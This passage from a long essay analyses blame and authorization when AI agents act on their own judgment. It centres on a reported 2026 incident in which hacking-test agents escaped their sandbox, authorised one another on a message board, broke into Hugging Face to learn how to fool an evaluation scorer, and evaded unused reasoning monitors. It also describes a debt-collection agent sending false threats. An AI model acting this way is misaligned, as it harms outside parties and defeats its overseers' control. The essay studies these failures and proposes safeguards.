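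Her answers to the agent's questions matter too. Suppose the agent asks, "May I mention the police?" and she replies, "Do whatever you think best, and don't send me the drafts." If she believes that false threats are likely, this is close to wilful blindness. But a manager who writes a vague instruction and then reads a sample of the messages every morning is not avoiding knowledge of what the agent writes.

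Often, though, an instruction is vague simply because it can't mention everything an agent must not do. A manager who had to list it all might as well write the messages herself. She probably never told her human collectors not to invent police action, because she expected them to know. The experiments suggest that leaving such things unsaid is riskier with a machine. Many human helpers refused or toned down a dishonest request even when it cost them money, so a manager could rely partly on their consciences to make up for a bad instruction. If she relies on an AI agent in the same way without testing it, she may be negligent, but that does not mean she wanted the threats.

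### Blame after delegation

People who delegate an unfair choice can also escape much of the blame for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, gave groups of four students in Zurich 20 points to share, each worth about $2.40. Player A could give everyone five points, or give A and B nine each and the other two players one each. In the main version, with 144 students, A could also leave this choice to B. One of the other two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the rest of the group.

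When A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% when it was not. Delegating was also A's most profitable option.

In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing unfairly in person. Some leniency is reasonable, because A had only taken a risk of unfairness. But about 40% of the Bs who got to choose were also unfair, so delegating to a person was about as risky, and A lost less than half as many points for it. The punishers did not know how often B would be unfair, but the most likely explanation is that they could blame B. Luck also mattered,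 since A lost only 0.56 points when the die picked the fair split.

An AI agent is neither a student nor a die. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user's and the AI's blame separately from 0 to 100. A first study of 50 people, in which the user had asked only for money, gave averages of 45 for the user and 78 for the AI. The next study varied what the user had asked for, with just over 50 people in each group:

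| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and hacked to pay for it | 49 | 73 |

It is reasonable to blame the user more for asking for a crime. Oddly, though, participants blamed the user almost equally whether or not the user had set an open-ended goal. This suggests that they paid little attention to whether it was careless to give an AI that goal without limits. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) proposes that people focus on whoever carries out a decision because that person works out where, when and how to act, and directly causes the result. Under class authorization, the AI agent does all of this.

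Participants also blamed the user less when the story included more parts or people. In one version, a language model planned the theft and a separate tool carried it out. The user had done the same thing as before, but the average blame fell from 50 to 28. Blame for the user also fell when the story added a developer who had skipped security tests, even though this user had left the AI unsupervised. A lender could therefore attract less blame just by describing its agent as "a planner, a writer and a sender".

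The effect can reverse when a person works alongside an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another human. This is compatible with Carro and Lagnado's findings, because they compared the human with the AI rather than with a human who has a different partner. But observers may blame the clerk who approves 40,000 messages a month for mistakes whose blame they would have split between two human colleagues.

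### Harm through others, and harm as a side effect

Observers are sometimes lenient even when the person behind a harm knew it would happen. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) told participants about a company that makes a cancer drug. In one version the company raised the price from $3 to $9 a pill, and in another it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version rated the direct increase as more unethical (6.85 on a scale from 1 to 10) than the sale (5.05). People who saw both versions together thought the sale was worse, presumably because they noticed that patients paid more after it.

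The researchers then set the final price at $9 in every version, and 518 people each read one of them. They rated the direct increase most harshly, at 7.45, and the sale at 5.85. The rating was 6.35 when the company knew that the buyer would raise the price. It was 6.62 when the smaller company was only selling the drug under contract for the larger one, so people were still more lenient even when the larger company had full control. But when 43 other people compared all the versions, they rated the company about as harshly for acting through someone else as for acting directly, provided it had known what would happen. They still excused it somewhat if its knowledge was unclear.

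People can also be too quick to decide that someone intended a harm. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme. The chairman knows that it will harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Of those who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, and he cared just as little, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. A second experiment gave a similar result with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers.

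By Bratman's tests, the chairman intends neither effect, because he would do nothing extra to bring either about. Knobe suggests that people call the harm intentional because they blame him for it. If so, an assessor who is angry with the lender may blame it first and infer intention from that blame. However, Knobe's chairman knew about the harm, so the experiment is more relevant to a lender that keeps an agent running after learning of the threats than to a manager who never imagined them.

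None of these experiments can settle how much blame anyone deserves. Knobe says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", and neither are average ratings. When people judge the same facts differently depending on whether they see one story or two, at least one of the judgments must be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the ratings alone. The participants also judged short stories or a game, without the records, arguments and time that a court or an incident reviewer would have.

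### Blame that moves to the victim

Courts cannot order an AI to pay, so jurors who blame one must assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidental harms involving AI, such as a data loss and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each participant judged two of four cases. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed the AI, its user and the victim.

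Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user, not just to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. Even a small shift can matter, because under the strictest American rule a victim who is 1% at fault recovers nothing. If a juror moved 1% of the agent's fault to the customer in message A, perhaps because the customer should have known that the threat was false, the customer could lose her whole claim.

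### Checks for an assessor

An assessor can guard against each of these mistakes with a simple change of procedure:

1. *Judge the instruction before learning what happened.* One reviewer should see only what the manager wrote and knew on 1 June, and decide how careful she was. This removes the effect of luck that appeared when players delegated to a die.
2. *Compare the act with a direct one.* The reviewer imagines that the manager typed message A herself, puts the two cases side by side, and lists the real differences in what she knew and controlled. Only those differences can justify treating her more leniently.
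3. *Ask early why the lender delegated.* In another experiment by Paharia and colleagues, people judged the drug company more harshly if they had first considered that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity (5.42 against 4.40). The reviewer should also consider innocent motives, such as cost, or the question will create a bias of its own.
4. *Replace the harm with a benefit.* Suppose that the relative who opened message B had kindly paid off the debt. A reviewer who would not say that the lender intended this should not say that it intended the disclosure on the same evidence.
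5. *Describe the software as a single system.* If the manager seems less blameworthy once the agent becomes a planner and a sender, the reviewer should ask what she did differently. A developer who skipped tests may deserve blame too, but that does not make the manager's instruction any more careful.
6. *Give reasons for any fault assigned to the customer.* If the customer's share rises after the reviewer takes the AI off the list, the reviewer should name something that she did wrong. Otherwise the increase is just the AI's share under another name.
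7. *Replace the AI with a human colleague.* If the reviewer would blame the clerk less for missing a threat that a human collector had written, the extra blame needs a reason, such as a warning she had received about the agent.

The manager on 1 June did not expect any threats, so that case is really different from a direct act. The head of collections on 14 July knew that more threats would follow. Her case differs very little from a direct act, so the fact that the agent wrote the words is hardly a reason to blame her less.

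## Applying the questions to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had approved a kind of action, but nobody had asked the agents to do this.

### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models were less inclined than usual to refuse hacking requests, and that it had left off the filters that normally block such work, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran in isolated environments and could reach only an internal service for installing software.

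Some of them found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, when the company did not yet know whose agents they were. The company found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July.

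The published figures differ mostly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 4½ days | From the first action that Hugging Face recovered (9 July) to the last (13 July) |
| About 2½ days | Time inside Hugging Face's own systems |
| About 17,600 actions | Actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
| Tens of thousands of agents | Agents that OpenAI launched on the test |
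| About 1,200 agents | Agents that used the main message board |
| About 700 agents | Agents that joined the attack |

The durations and the number of actions come from Hugging Face's later timeline. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company corrected its wording to separate the two durations. In its first announcement, the company wrote "a weekend", which fits the worst part of the intrusion. Reports of "five days" probably count every date from 9 to 13 July.

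The numbers of agents come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers, from the AI evaluator METR and the safety laboratory Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what agents did and reasoned. They counted about 1,200 agents collaborating, although Axios' report on their investigation, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), gives the number as "thousands". The researchers' figures are estimates, because they had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents sometimes made mistakes.

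### What OpenAI approved

Unlike the lender, which could say that its instruction never mentioned threats, OpenAI had set an exercise that was entirely about hacking. But the intrusion was outside the authorization, because OpenAI had approved hacking only the program in each task, and only through the flaw that the task specified. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions made this clear and warned agents that any other approach would fail. The purpose of the test supports the same reading, since stealing an answer doesn't show that an agent could work one out.

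Some agents reasoned in the same way before they attacked. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but also that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Their reasoning is better evidence than the explanation PocketOS's agent produced after deleting the database, because these agents were still deciding what to do. It suggests that the instruction was clear enough and the agents understood it.

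One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. But nobody at OpenAI had given the second agent the power to permit attacks on other companies, so it could not authorize the first to carry one out. If one agent could authorize another without having been given that power, any two agents could approve any action.

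OpenAI says it did not approve of cheating, but its training process rewarded cheating in one exercise. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. If the head of collections had promoted a collector for bending the rules, an assessor would reasonably take her next instruction as permission to bend them again. But a reward shows approval only if the person giving it knows what it is for, just as a principal must know the facts to ratify an act. OpenAI says it discovered this case while investigating the intrusion. If staff had noticed such cheating earlier and left the rewards in place, OpenAI's claim that it did not approve would be much weaker.

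### Under what description OpenAI intended the act

If asked why they were running the agents, OpenAI's staff could have said they wanted to know how well the models exploit software, so that they could choose suitable safeguards. Breaking into Hugging Face is not part of that answer. If every agent had stayed inside the test environment, OpenAI would have got everything it wanted, and more reliable results. It intended each run as a test of hacking, but not as an intrusion into another company.

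OpenAI did intend hacking, but the programs in ExploitGym were there for agents to attack, so the hacking it intended had no victim. Transferring that intention to Hugging Face would not turn it into an intention to harm anyone. One could compare the agents' hitting the wrong target to Smith's shooting at Black and killing White, but Smith meant to kill someone. OpenAI was more like a hunter who shoots at a duck and hits a person, though a hunter can still be very careless.

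### A means to the test score

The agents used the intrusion as a means to an end. At first, in July, OpenAI said that they had broken in to steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. The agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Many attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how that scorer worked and how to fool it.

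The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer, 89 cited solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 cited wanting to help their peers. Most gave several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

The agents' conduct also meets Bratman's tests. They reasoned about how to get in and looked for another route when they were blocked. An agent that had organised much of the cheating joined in because it hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. If OpenAI had published its scoring code, most of the agents would presumably have had little reason to break in.

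OpenAI's version of the test did not have the scorer that the agents feared. It never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The intrusion was still a means to their goal, just as a burglar who breaks into an empty safe still does it to get money.

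The intrusion was not OpenAI's means, because the company wanted a measurement and cheating would have spoiled it. But OpenAI can't easily defend the intrusion as a side effect under the doctrine of double effect either. The test had a good purpose, but the doctrine also requires people to keep the harm small. Whether OpenAI met that requirement depends on what it knew and what it could have done about it.

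### What OpenAI knew before it restarted the test

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board and moving through the internal network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the software service, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it had found and rebuilt the service. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

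There is a good case that OpenAI was reckless. In the law firm briefing *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by running a highly capable model on hacking tasks with safeguards deliberately off and some connection to the outside. The warnings strengthen this argument, because by 5 July OpenAI was already repairing damage from agents that had broken out of their limits.

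It had also given them a reason to try. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent.

Some of the missing precautions count against OpenAI more than others. A filter that blocks hacking would have defeated the purpose of a hacking test, so leaving it off was reasonable if the isolation was good enough. But OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning during much of its other work, and it did not do so during these tests, even though monitoring would not have made the agents any worse at hacking. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system it had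 in July may have been less effective, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight, but even a weaker monitor might have detected hundreds of agents organising an attack.

OpenAI's staff were arguably not reckless, because they did not ignore the danger. They had tested the isolation, they closed the routes they found in July, and the agents then escaped through flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Everything the responders had seen in June and July also concerned OpenAI's own systems. Someone might honestly have expected the next failure to be another internal outage, which is a less serious risk than an attack on an outsider.

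This defence is weaker than it looks, because a person can be reckless without foreseeing the details. The relevant risk was that agents would find another way out and misuse whatever they reached, and the internet is full of other people's systems. Agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, although OpenAI's report does not say that anyone noticed at the time.

As with the lender's 40,000 messages, even a rare fault was likely to appear among tens of thousands of agents. The agents were also not independent, because the first to find a route could tell the rest. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. An estimate based on how one agent behaves alone would therefore have been much too low.

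OpenAI was probably negligent, since it had a monitor it could have used and a recent reason to use it. Whether anyone was reckless depends on what the people who approved the restart on 7 July understood. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response had not grasped the significance of the message board, but the independent investigators had agreed not to examine how the company handled the warnings. It may also be that one team knew about the internet access in May and another knew about the outage in July. Some American courts add together what a company's employees know. That may be a fair way to decide what the company should have known, but it does not show that any one person saw the whole risk and accepted it.

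### Who answers

The lender could at least point to the developer of its agent's model, but OpenAI occupies all of Hilbert's layers because it trained the models, deployed them, chose the test and oversaw it. The agents' choices do not relieve OpenAI of responsibility, for the same reason that the debt-collection agent's choices do not relieve the lender.

Flaws in the software service and in Hugging Face's systems also contributed to the intrusion, as did credentials that some users had left exposed on the internet. A company that leaves a weakness in its software may owe its own customers an explanation, but this does not reduce what OpenAI owes to the company its agents attacked.

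Whoever was on call at OpenAI on 27 June let the test continue, which looks bad now. Before blaming that person, an assessor should find out whether they knew about the events of May, had authority to stop the test, and had any rule for when to do so. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because these rules came only afterwards, much of the fault seems to lie with whoever was responsible for writing them.

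OpenAI has partly answered for the intrusion. It published a detailed report, admitted that the incident "should never have occurred" and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. But it set the period those outsiders could investigate, and the questions they agreed on with OpenAI didn't cover how well its safeguards had worked. Hugging Face, or a court, is entitled to ask about the safeguards and about events outside that period.

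### Hacking law and the worm of 1988

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not fit these facts well. One of its offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information. Another is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causing damage. Cohen and colleagues rely on the second offence because its recklessness standard seems to suit a company that turned off its safeguards. But that standard applies only to the damage; the access must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

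*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows that a person can intend unauthorized access without intending the harm it causes. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. He meant it to spread without disrupting anyone's work, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended the harm. The appeals court held that, under the law's wording at the time, he had to intend only the unauthorized access. Congress has since rewritten the offence, but the distinction between intending access and intending harm remains.

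This is less damaging for OpenAI than it first looks, even though its software also spread further than anyone intended. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers and was wrong only about how much trouble it would cause there, whereas OpenAI never meant its agents to enter Hugging Face at all. A closer comparison would be a student who built such a program to run on a closed laboratory network and failed to keep it in. The ruling in *Morris* would not be enough to convict that student, because the prosecution would still have to prove intentional access.

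Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a software update that allegedly caused unintended damage to a car's system. The same difficulty arises because Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that federal prosecutors must also be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks that only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know what its agents might do. That is a strong argument about the next intrusion, but it cannot show what OpenAI knew in July. Foreseeing that agents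 may escape is also different from intending them to enter someone's computer.

### An employee or a tool

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident. Ohm thought the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's "own confession of guilt". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that nobody blames a tool. Both comparisons direct attention to the company, but they are incompatible because one treats the AI as an employee and the other treats it as a tool.

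Ohm's replacement of the AI with an employee adds a guilty mind, because an employee who broke into Hugging Face would know that it was wrong and intend to do it. American courts can treat an employee's crime as the company's if the employee committed it in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit, sometimes even if the employee disobeyed instructions. No court has yet treated an AI agent's reasoning as a guilty mind that can be attributed to a company. The exercise therefore shows how serious the acts were, but it assumes an answer to who intended them.

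If the agents are tools, we have to look for the guilty mind among the people who used them. This is a good reply to the claim that the AI did it and OpenAI did not. But people can injure others with a tool intentionally, recklessly, carelessly or by bad luck, and comparing the agents to tools does not show which of these happened at OpenAI.

### The lawsuit and California's law

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law against knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone or something else to access it. LASST also argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST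 wants the court to prevent another intrusion, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

California's wording fits the case better than the federal Act's, because a company can "cause" access without sending the commands itself. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. The warnings of June and July are important evidence, but they show only that OpenAI knew its agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, not that it knew they were entering Hugging Face's.

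LASST also relies on California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the customer sued the lender in California, the lender could therefore not escape liability just because the agent wrote the threat. But defendants can still dispute causation and argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and AB 316 does not remove the need to prove any knowledge or intention that another law requires.

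### Paying without fault

Ohm proposed going further and making AI companies strictly liable. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Hugging Face could then recover its losses without proving what anyone at OpenAI knew on 7 July. That would be a great advantage, since OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The rule would also give companies a reason to look for precautions that a court might never think to require.

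One objection to strict liability is that it would also fall on companies that test dangerous abilities carefully, and might discourage them from testing. But the owners of other systems that a test might damage did not agree to bear that cost. If a test is worth running, the company can usually insure against the damage or include the cost in the price of its products.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive adopts a more limited form of liability without fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless. If a product is so complex that a claimant would have great difficulty proving a defect, a court can presume one. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

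The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI never put the main model involved on the market. It might not help the customer who received message A either, because it covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data, but not money that someone paid because they were frightened.

Strict liability, which doesn't require fault, can determine who pays without determining what anyone intended. Suppose a second company had ordered its agents to break into Hugging Face and had done the same damage. Both companies would owe the same compensation under strict liability. But the people who gave the order could go to prison, and a prosecutor seeking the same punishment for OpenAI's staff would still have to prove their state of mind.

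## How to write the authorization

The collections manager's one sentence gave the agent a goal and left almost everything else open. A better authorization for the same work might read:

1. Write to customers whose payments are at least 14 days late in that day's records, so that each of them, and nobody else, learns what they owe and can choose a plan they can afford.
2. Never lie, never put pressure on customers through other people, and mention no consequence of missing a payment except those on the attached list.
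3. Get a person's approval before writing to anyone who shares an address, disputes the debt or has a note about illness or bereavement on file.
4. Send at most 2,000 messages a month without approval, and at most one a week to any customer.
5. If a case is unclear, or a customer says something is wrong, hold further messages and ask. No answer means no.
6. Only the senior collector on duty may approve a message. She may refuse any message and may stop the whole campaign.
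7. This permission ends on 31 August. Stop earlier if a customer complains of a threat or if the developer changes the model.

Each of these steps has a reason behind it, and each can fail.

### Effects and forbidden means

Software permissions usually name tools, but a permission such as "may send email" covers both a polite reminder and a false threat. The first step is therefore to describe the effects the messages should have on people. The phrase "and nobody else" gives an agent that sees four surnames at one address a reason to stop, which the manager's original sentence did not.

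This step is weak because an agent has to predict effects and can't know who will open an envelope. The manager should therefore tie each effect to something the agent can check, such as the address field. Anthropic says the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination before the agent uploads it, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another.

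The second step is to name forbidden methods, since an agent looking for ways to get people to pay will find some that work but that nobody at the lender wants. A list of banned words is easy to get round, since a filter that catches "police" can miss "officers". A long list can also suggest that anything missing from it is allowed. For the most dangerous subject, the consequences of not paying, it is safer to list what the agent may say. If the list contains only a late fee and a note on the customer's credit file, the agent may not threaten arrest, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

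Software can enforce some of these bans. Anthropic's classifier never approves certain acts, such as sending secrets outside a company, and organisations can add their own bans. A user who wants such an act done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This helps an assessor, because bypassing a ban is a deliberate step that few innocent people would take.

### Groups of cases that need approval

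Harm is often concentrated in a small part of a class. Suppose 4,000 of the lender's 40,000 monthly messages go to addresses that its records show as shared, and those messages cause 18 of the 20 disclosures. The disclosure rate is then one in 222 for messages to shared addresses and one in 18,000 for the rest.

A collector who spends two minutes on each of the 4,000 messages, looking for a safer way to reach the customer, needs 133 hours a month, which costs about £2,700 at £20 an hour. If she prevents 16 disclosures that would each have done £500 of harm, she prevents £8,000 of harm. Giving the other 36,000 messages the same attention would take 1,200 hours and cost £24,000, and would prevent at most two disclosures. Approving every message separately would therefore be a poor use of the lender's money, and the collector would be less alert by the time she reached the dangerous ones.

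Requiring the agent to ask a person about a certain group of cases works only if the agent can recognise the group beforehand. An instruction to ask about "vulnerable customers" does nothing if no file records who they are. The group also tends to grow, because someone adds another category after each complaint, until the queue of questions is too long for anyone to read properly.

Valente, in *The Interposition Problem*, suggests deciding which acts need approval by asking whether the act can be undone, how much it matters, whether it expresses something essential about the person it is done for, and whether there is time for a review. Letters to shared addresses would need approval because they could reveal a debt to a relative, which can't be undone. Setting the date of an instalment usually wouldn't, since a mistake can be corrected. Valente would also forbid agents to make binding contractual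 commitments on their own, which would stop the lender's agent from agreeing payment plans. This ban seems too strict for a plan that the customer can cancel, though it is sensible for one that makes her give up a legal claim.

### A harm budget

The limit in the fourth clause comes from a harm budget, which is the expected amount of a particular harm that a deployer will accept in a given period. The expected number of disclosures is *np*(1 − *c*), where *n* is the number of messages, *p* is the chance that a message discloses a debt, and *c* is the share of disclosures that the lender's checks prevent. If one message in 2,000 discloses a debt and there are no checks, a budget of one disclosure a month allows 2,000 messages a month.

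| Messages a month | Disclosures that checks prevent | Expected disclosures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2,000 | None | 1 | 63% |
| 40,000 | 80% | 4 | 98% |
| 40,000 | 95% | 1 | 63% |

A budget of one expected disclosure therefore doesn't make a disclosure unlikely. A lender that wanted at most a 5% chance of any disclosure could send only about 100 messages a month. The limit can rise once the lender knows which messages are more likely to disclose a debt. If messages to addresses that aren't shared disclose a debt only once in 18,000, a budget of one allows 18,000 of them, although the lender must also count any disclosures that the collector misses among messages to shared addresses.

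The third row describes the lender after it has hired the collector, who prevents 16 of every 20 disclosures. Four a month remain, and the chance of at least one is 98% in one month and over 99.9% in two. The lender therefore still knows that its campaign will harm people, and it still has to justify the campaign by showing that the payment plans do enough good and that it could not reasonably prevent the other four disclosures. It can't show the latter if a single £3,000 change to its software would stop most of them.

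The budget is only for side effects that remain after reasonable precautions. It should not include false threats, because threats bring in money, so the lender would profit from using up its allowance. A manager who budgeted for five false threats a month would be close to permitting five. The right response to even one is to stop and find out why it happened, as the seventh clause requires.

The calculation is only as good as the estimate of *p*. If the lender finds one disclosure in its first 2,000 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 79,000 to one in 360. At 40,000 messages a month, that could mean anywhere from one disclosure every two months to 111 a month. The lender will probably undercount, since it learns about an opened letter only if someone complains. It should start from the pessimistic end of the range, which allows about 360 messages,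 and raise the limit as evidence comes in.

Deployers can get around a cap by splitting the work. A manager who has used up her 2,000 messages might start a second campaign with its own 2,000, so the cap has to cover everything the lender's agents send.

### Who answers the agent's questions

However careful the manager is, the agent will meet cases she did not foresee. If it has to stop and ask in those cases, a person can decide once the facts are available. This fails if the agent doesn't notice that a case is unusual, or if it asks so often that people stop reading its questions. It also fails if the agent accepts a "yes" from something with no authority to give one, as an agent did before it joined the attack on Hugging Face.

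Specific triggers help with the first problem. In a Utah pilot, an AI from Legion Health may renew existing prescriptions, except those for controlled drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the case goes to a licensed clinician if the patient shows signs of mania, has thoughts of suicide or severe side effects, or is pregnant. Patients can also ask for a human at any time. The lender should offer the same option, because the person affected often knows what the agent doesn't. The man who received message C knew that his account was not late, and under the fifth clause his reply would have stopped further messages.

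The approver needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad message and enough power to refuse it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, warn that people who supervise increasingly independent systems may keep formal legal responsibility while losing the practical ability to understand or intervene. For an AI that drafts contracts for a lawyer, they suggest requiring the lawyer to approve key clauses. A junior assistant's approval would be much less valuable, since the assistant might not understand what a changed clause does.

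Mateescu argues that delegation is legitimate only if it preserves people's practical abilities, because those who repeatedly delegate a task may lose the judgement they need to supervise it. The senior collector should therefore keep handling some accounts herself. She also needs to be able to refuse a message without having to make up the lost time in the evening.

The lender can measure how well she does by putting a few known bad messages in her queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If she caught 13.6% of the problems, as Anthropic's testers did, she would prevent two or three of the 18 disclosures at shared addresses. Her time would cost £2,700 and prevent about £1,200 of harm, and 17 or 18 disclosures a month would remain. Her rate may be much better than this, because checking an address is a different task from checking a command.

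### Expiry and review

A permission with no end date can stay in force after the facts it was based on have changed. An expiry date means someone has to decide again, using what they have learned since. This matters for blame as well as safety, because a manager who renews an instruction after reading complaints takes the risk knowingly.

The usual failure is automatic renewal, where the manager clicks "renew all" every quarter without reconsidering anything. The lender should require her to read the number of complaints, refusals and known harms before she can renew. Some events should also end the permission early. One is a new version of the model, since the lender measured the error rate of the old version.

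An expired permission does not stop an agent whose login still works. Whoever sets the expiry date should make the agent's credentials expire on the same day. Otherwise, an agent may find and use a leftover token, as PocketOS's agent did.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the AI prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and that Nolla's clinicians handle any other medication.

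ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), based on the company's announcement, describes oversight that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a human. To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

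These stages provide different evidence about what people intended. In the first, two physicians' approvals show that they meant a particular patient to have a particular treatment. In the second, a physician who reads the case a week later cannot have intended that prescription when the AI issued it. But she learns from the review how often the AI makes mistakes, which affects what she knowingly risks with the next patient.

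The targets are weaker than they may sound. Even if one patient in 170 suffered a serious adverse event, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. The monthly sample also has a 90% chance of missing any single mistake. It is better at finding repeated mistakes. If the AI makes the same mistake 20 times in a month, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one instance.

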